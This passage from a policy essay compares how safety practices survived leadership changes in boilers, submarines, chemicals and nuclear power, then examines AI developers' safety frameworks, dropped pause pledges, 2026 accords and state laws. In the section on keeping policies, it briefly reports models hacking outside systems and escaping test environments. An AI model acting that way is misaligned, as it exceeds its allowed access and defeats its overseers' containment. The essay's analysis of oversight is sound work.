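In biotechnology, leadership passed only partly to newcomers. Genentech led the early research, but Eli Lilly, which had sold animal insulin for decades, brought the first genetically engineered drug to market in 1982 under a license from Genentech. The Asilomar precautions survived the arrival of start-ups, but this was a fairly easy test because the rules loosened just as companies needed to manufacture. Nobody knows how many small companies ignored the rules, because NIH didn't inspect companies.

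### Boiler insurance and boiler laws

In the 1860s, a steam boiler exploded in the United States about once every four days. Members of a discussion group in Hartford, Connecticut, proposed selling insurance together with inspections, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866. According to Munich Re, which now owns the company, the group saw the insurance as an incentive to inspect and a guarantee that the inspection was good.

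If a $10 inspection cuts the yearly chance of a $10,000 explosion from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500, it saves the insurer $30 a year in expected claims. An owner who has never had an explosion may doubt that the inspection is worth $10, but an insurer that covers many boilers has to pay for the explosions that happen. Its inspectors also learn what goes wrong at many companies. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reports that in one early month, the Hartford company's inspectors made 180 visits and examined 332 boilers, 84 of them internally.

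The insurer eventually turned what it had learned into design rules. According to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, it developed the "Hartford Standards" in 1888, and the boiler manufacturers' association later adopted them. Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler* adds that they "quickly became the specifications" for making and maintaining boilers, though this is a company's account of its own influence. The standards had no legal force over owners who didn't buy insurance.

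State law closed part of that gap. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state had another serious explosion in 1906. A five-person board then drafted rules that the Massachusetts legislature endorsed, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The rules limited cast-iron boilers, for example, to a pressure of 25 pounds per square inch.

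ASME produced a fuller code in 1914, over objections from some boiler makers and railroad managers. The railroads wanted different inspection requirements, but Congress had already put locomotive boilers under federal inspection in 1911. States gradually wrote the ASME code into law, and nearly all now regulate boilers.

During these decades a newcomer took the lead in large boilers. Babcock & Wilcox, founded in 1867, made boilers that heated water in many narrow tubes instead of one big shell, and it became a leading supplier to power stations, including Edison's on Pearl Street. The change in market leader did little to weaken inspection because insurers and state inspectors checked every boiler, whoever had made it.

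Inspection explains only part of the later fall in explosions. Boilermakers switched from wrought iron to steel, and a burst tube in a water-tube boiler releases much less energy than a burst shell. Owners who bought insurance may also have been more careful from the start.

### What customers can require

A large customer can impose a practice on its suppliers without waiting for a law, as the US Navy did with submarines. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy took 54 days to set up a program called SUBSAFE, which requires contractors to document and certify the design, materials, construction and testing of parts that keep water out or help the submarine recover from flooding.

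The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill reported that the Navy had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. At the loss rate before SUBSAFE, it would have lost about 15 by then. The comparison is rough because the earlier period includes much more primitive vessels, but the change is large.

Many of the Navy's contractors also worked for the offshore oil industry and seemed to cope well with SUBSAFE. Yet the oil industry had no equivalent system when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded. A supplier can therefore learn a practice to meet one customer's demands without having to use it for anyone else.

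Private companies can also make demands of each other. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program asked members to audit the environmental performance of their suppliers and customers, and to train them where necessary. This could have spread the program's practices to companies outside it, but it's unclear how often members did these audits and training or whether they helped.

### Responsible Care without penalties

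Nash points out that trade associations have generally required environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider unsafe. The chemical industry fit that description after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Canadian chemical companies launched a code called Responsible Care in 1985, and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in 1989.

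King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how the American program worked in the 1990s. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The pollution code, for instance, called for continuing reductions in waste but didn't specify their size. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

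King and Lenox tested whether the program reduced pollution, using reports that 3,606 plants filed with the government between 1987 and 1996. About 1,500 companies owned these plants. The program had only 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

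Companies with unusually high emissions were more likely to be members, and after 1990 members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's permanent characteristics, though this test had little power because few companies joined or left. The results show no sign that membership reduced pollution.

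Total emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1989, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among companies outside Responsible Care and by less than 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped by drawing attention to non-members. But the government also began publishing plants' emissions in 1989, which put pressure on all companies.

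The program seems to have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Their main estimate is that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66, which would be a reduction of about 15 percent from the same starting level.

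The larger estimate depends on the assumption that regulators' pressure over pollution affected accidents only by making companies join. That is debatable, since a company under pressure over its emissions might also maintain its equipment better. Both methods still show fewer accidents. But members' plants polluted about 16 percent more than comparable plants, according to estimates that account for companies' decisions to join.

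The contrast makes sense if companies put more effort into practices that protect them directly. An explosion destroys the owner's plant and stops production, while routine pollution mostly harms other people.

Some members joined the program without changing much, and King and Lenox thought that informed outsiders with the power to impose penalties might solve this problem. In 2005, the program made third-party certification mandatory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no clear average effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found none on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Auditors mainly checked whether companies had the required management systems, so a plant could pass without reducing its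 emissions.

Chemical companies that stayed out of the industry's program lost little, because they could share much of the benefit of a better reputation without following the codes. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the program was created. Leadership didn't pass to newcomers. DuPont, Dow and other established producers stayed near the top, so the program is better evidence about how a practice spreads among existing rivals than about what new leaders do.

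### Why nuclear operators police one another

The nuclear industry built a stricter system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. By December the industry had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). All US operators joined, and INPO began inspecting their plants.

According to the commission, around 2010 teams of about 20 inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of each team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other operators for that inspection alone. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more preparing and reviewing their findings. The inspections enforced good practice and also spread it, because inspectors took useful ideas back to their own plants.

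INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of the 26 operating companies and revealed all the grades. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 triggered a shutdown. INPO last gave a 5 in the late 1980s.

Nuclear operators had a financial reason to care about safety at each other's plants. Under a 1975 amendment to the Price-Anderson Act, the law on nuclear liability, an accident that exceeded private insurance could cost the owner of every other large reactor up to $5 million. Congress raised the limit to $63 million in 1988. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and writes that a plant outside the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

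Shared liability can't be the whole explanation, because the 1975 rule was in force for four years before INPO existed. Three Mile Island showed operators that they faced a bigger risk, because one company's accident could turn the public and regulators against all of them. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main history of INPO, takes its title from this dependence.

Chemical companies depended on one another's reputations too, but they had no comparable enforcement. Rees credits INPO's success partly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. There were also far fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies. Regulated utilities seldom competed for customers, so they could share what they knew without helping a rival.

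Industries without a strong regulator have had worse results. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The SEC's chairman called the program "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis.

INPO's effect on safety is hard to measure because every American operator joined, leaving none for comparison. But a later change in ownership tested whether safe operation depended on the original companies. From the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold or transferred 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity. Critics feared that the new owners would skimp on safety.

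Hausman (2014) compared these reactors with those that utilities kept, and found that safety didn't get worse and may have improved. Fires, unplanned power changes and serious enforcement actions became less common, and workers received less radiation. Corrections to the data on emergency shutdowns make the improvement in that measure much smaller, and it becomes statistically insignificant without 2008 and 2009. The evidence that safety didn't get worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improved.

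The new owners had a financial reason to be careful, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Many of them already ran reactors elsewhere, and both INPO and the NRC kept inspecting. The practices survived under favorable conditions that a start-up with no experience and no regulator wouldn't have.

Hausman also warns that everyday incidents are an imperfect guide to the risk of a catastrophe, and that the result might not hold if regulation weakened. The owner of a plant about to close might skip repairs because it has little future profit to protect.

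## What happens to AI safety commitments when the leading developers change?

The reactors that changed owners kept the same inspectors and regulator. A new leader in AI would face much weaker oversight. The current leaders' main safety practice is the frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. At least twelve companies have one. But the leaders have weakened their frameworks' most demanding promise, to stop if safeguards weren't ready, and several companies behind them have never published a framework.

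### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It used if-then commitments. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. Anthropic grouped these protections into numbered levels. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly blank because it couldn't yet say what much stronger models would need.

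Anthropic (2026), in a post about a later revision, recalls hoping that competitors would copy the policy and that governments would build on it. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes what the three had in common, including attention to biological weapons and cyberattacks. Some companies also copied one of Anthropic's protections, software that screens questions and answers for help with biological weapons.

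At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. A later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve that had published one, including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. METR's undated list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. About 60 percent of the companies therefore kept the promise, including all of today's leaders.

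### The promise to pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the strictest part of Anthropic's original policy, which said that the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models outgrew the company's ability to make them safe.

Anthropic and OpenAI both later made their safeguards depend partly on competitors. In October 2024, Anthropic said in a footnote to version 2.0 of its policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protections. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 without its earlier promise to pause, and revised the policy four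 more times by July.

Anthropic says its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove the risk was high. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped. And one company alone might be unable to provide the protections that later levels would need. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible."

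Anthropic's new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic would extend its existing level 3 protections to more kinds of misuse. For the industry, it recommends that even a well-funded team should be unlikely to get past the protections or steal the model, which would probably take much stronger security.

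GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic didn't lower any protection already in place. Anthropic also added regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a list of public safety goals. But a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum post, called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive." That seems right, even though the 2024 footnote had already allowed an exception, because a promise to pause matters most when competitors are not pausing, and the revision exempts that case.

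### Publishing a policy and keeping it

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is the best outside comparison of the developers. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The table combines their findings with letter grades from Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) and scores out of 4 from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

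| Company | Result | Published framework | A criticism from the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Yes | It dropped its promise to pause |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Yes | Its leaders can overrule its safety advisers |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Yes | It is unclear who could stop a release against the executives' wishes |
| Meta | Fourth | Yes | It has no way to audit whether it follows its framework |
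| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba | Fifth and sixth, in some order | No | They leave safety largely to Chinese regulation |
| xAI | Seventh, failing | Yes | Nothing in its procedures links a dangerous test result to a decision about release |
| DeepSeek | Eighth, failing | No | It has no published policy for whistleblowers |
| Mistral | Last, failing | Not a full one | Its leaders play down the risks |

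xAI has a framework and still ranks below two Chinese companies that don't, so publishing one is a poor guide to the rest of a company's conduct. The trend is also mixed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own.

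The grades are expert opinions, and the institute that commissioned them campaigns for stricter control of AI. The reviewers relied on public documents and a survey of the companies, so they could judge what a company had promised much better than what it did in private. They also didn't grade Moonshot, the leading open-weight developer.

There is less evidence about whether companies keep their promises. Cumming (2025), in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, announced the same institute's previous index, in which a panel found a wide gap between commitments and practices at eight companies. The panel made a broad judgment and did not count promises kept and broken.

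Anthropic has kept some specific commitments. In May 2025 it turned on its level 3 protections although it wasn't sure its model was dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company met a goal of finding ways around its biological safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

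OpenAI's record looks worse in at least one case. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments. These incidents show that having a safety framework didn't prevent the kind of behavior it was meant to catch, though they don't prove that any company broke its framework.

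### Do people carry the practices with them?

Anthropic is the natural case for testing whether new developers inherit safety practices, because all seven of its founders came from OpenAI. They couldn't have brought a safety framework with them, since OpenAI had none when they left. Anthropic wrote its own more than two years after it started, and OpenAI followed its example by publishing one three months later.

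xAI is a discouraging case. Musk had helped to found OpenAI, and many of xAI's first researchers had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Yet the index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. In fairness, xAI also started before either of those companies had a framework to copy. Someone who leaves today would know how one works, but if the law firms that Phillips studied are a guide, the practice is most likely to survive when the founder used to be in charge of it.

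Hiring can spread a practice even if nobody leaves to start a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says that many recruits choose the company because of a responsible practice it has adopted. He asks them to give that reason to the employers they turned down, and says those employers almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, although Amodei has an obvious interest in saying so and gives no figures. The effect would be small on a company that recruits from a different pool, as most Chinese developers do.

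Staff changes can also weaken a commitment inside the company that made it. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for dropping Anthropic's specific commitments, wasn't there when the company made them.

### Agreements that companies can decline to sign

Two agreements in the autumn of 2026 covered different sets of companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed one of them, a White House accord, on September 29. It calls for four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding.

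The Paris Call followed on November 9. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promised to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training. They also promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk." OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the call sets no shared limits on risk.

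Google and Meta had already accepted outside audits in the White House accord, so their absence from the Paris agreement matters less than that of Chinese developers, who signed neither and are among the companies most likely to join the frontier. Both agreements also exclude companies that have yet to be founded.

OpenAI proposed something stricter in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that they would need to show adequate safeguards before each step up, and that OpenAI suggests measuring ability by how well a model predicts text.

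Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on that measure and offered to work together, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that it would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks and can improve the model without making it better at predicting text.

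Even with a perfect measure, companies outside the agreement would be a problem. If the leaders stopped at a limit for eight months, a rival eight months behind that kept its pace would catch up, and the limit would have helped a company that never accepted it become a leader. The danger is smaller if followers depend on the leaders' models to make progress, as Second Thoughts argued Chinese developers do.

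### Laws and the companies they miss

A law can bind a new leading developer that never made a voluntary safety commitment. Anthropic says its framework and others like it informed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. If so, Anthropic's example may influence its successors mainly through legislation, much as an engineers' boiler code did once states adopted it.

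SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, so breaking a published commitment can now violate the law. But each company still writes its own framework and may weaken it later if it publishes the change and its reasons. The index's reviewers noticed that five companies, including Meta and xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. xAI's framework still didn't tie test results to decisions.

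The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, or 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

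A revenue test can miss a company that rises quickly. A laboratory as well funded as Safe Superintelligence could train a frontier model before it sold anything. California counts a developer as large only if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that earned $60 million in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028 would therefore have no duty to publish a framework until 2029, even if it had led the field for most of 2028.

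The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk, whatever the developer's revenue. Frontier models passed that threshold years ago. The rule would cover a rich start-up or a Chinese company as soon as it offered such a model in Europe, but not while it used the model only in its own laboratory elsewhere.

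| Channel | Start-up with little revenue | Chinese developer | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and staff | Possible, if they ran safety work before | Unlikely | Through hiring |
| White House accord | Only if it joins | No Chinese company signed | Signed |
| Paris Call | Only if it joins | No Chinese company signed | Did not sign |
| California and New York laws | Not the main duties | In principle, if its revenue is high enough | Yes |
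| EU AI Act | Yes, once it offers the model in Europe | Yes, once it offers the model in Europe | Yes |

A state might also find it hard to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no American office, especially one that lets anyone download its models for free.

### A follower that acted without a rule

Moonshot made a safety decision that no agreement required. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, which is still higher than the previous model's 33 percent.

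The method suits an open-weight model. Anthropic can screen what people ask Claude because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic controls or rents. Anyone who downloads Kimi can switch off such a screen, but would find it harder to teach the model something it never learned.

Moonshot gave up some ability that customers might have paid for, which is evidence that a follower can act on its own. The company may also have wanted to calm American officials, who had accused it of copying Anthropic's model. The effect was modest. The removal lowered the new model's hacking score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.5 points it would otherwise have gained over the old model, so the new model was still far better at hacking.

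### If the lead passes to another company

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a new company will lead, and a 50 percent chance that such a company would adopt a given safety practice or an equivalent. If one of the present leaders stays in front, the chance that it will follow the practice is 90 percent. The probability that the practice governs the leader, whoever it is, is then:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78

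The present leaders' behavior affects the result more than the newcomer's, because one of them will probably still be ahead. Lowering their figure from 0.9 to 0.7 would reduce the result to 0.64, while lowering the newcomer's from 0.5 to 0.3 would reduce it only to 0.72. If the chance of a new leader is 20 to 25 percent, as in the forecast for 2030, the original result rises to about 0.81.

The figure of 0.5 for newcomers may be too high. Of the six companies in the index outside the frontier, only Meta and xAI had published a full framework. Applying the half-case method used for the historical transitions to two out of six gives 36 percent, which would lower the result to 0.74. A company that overtook the others might be even less likely to adopt a burdensome practice if skipping such practices helped it get ahead. But taking the lead would also bring more attention from regulators and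 large customers, and enough revenue to come under the state laws.

No single number fits every practice. These are rough judgments, again with a 30 percent chance of a new leader:

| Practice | A present leader follows it | A new leader adopts it | It governs the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Letting outsiders test models before release | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 |
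| Promising to pause whatever competitors do | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The law supports the first practice, and mostly voluntary agreements support the second. The third has almost disappeared among today's leading developers, so replacing them would make little difference to it.

If any frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon, every frontier developer needs safeguards, not just the leader. If two of today's leaders each have a 90 percent chance of following a safety practice and one new company at the frontier has a 50 percent chance, the chance that all three follow it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 41 percent. This calculation assumes the three decisions are independent, which they aren't, since a law could push all of them the same way. But it shows why a practice can be common among leaders and still not be followed by every frontier developer.

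### Does a safety-minded company have to lead?

Amodei argues that Anthropic can make the whole industry safer by competing at the frontier. If it shows that a safety practice is affordable, its rivals lose an excuse for not adopting it, and recruits, customers and journalists start asking them about it. He calls this a race to the top. He says it works better for the company in the lead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

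The spread of the frameworks is the best evidence for Amodei's view, but it supports only part of it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied Anthropic's policy in 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI led and Anthropic was a smaller competitor. Anthropic had to be good enough for its choices to matter to the others, but it didn't have to lead. Amodei accepts in a footnote that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

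The case against racing for the lead is that a company ends up abandoning the practices it meant to spread. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic likewise argues in its policy that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models.

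That argument is coherent, but any developer can use it, and each one that does gives the others more reason to do the same. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen." It gave up the promise in advance, around the time its own models were taking the lead. Competition was only one of its reasons. Another was ambiguous tests, which would have made the old thresholds hard to apply even for a company with no rivals.

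Anthropic has since done part of what it stopped promising to do. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, so this step is narrower than the one the old policy described. But Anthropic loses sales while its competitors are free to release new models, which counts against the idea that a company near the front can never hold back.

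The pause will support Amodei's larger claim if OpenAI and Google hold back comparable models, because Anthropic's position will then have helped to set a norm. If they use the time to overtake Anthropic, other developers will have less reason to follow its example.
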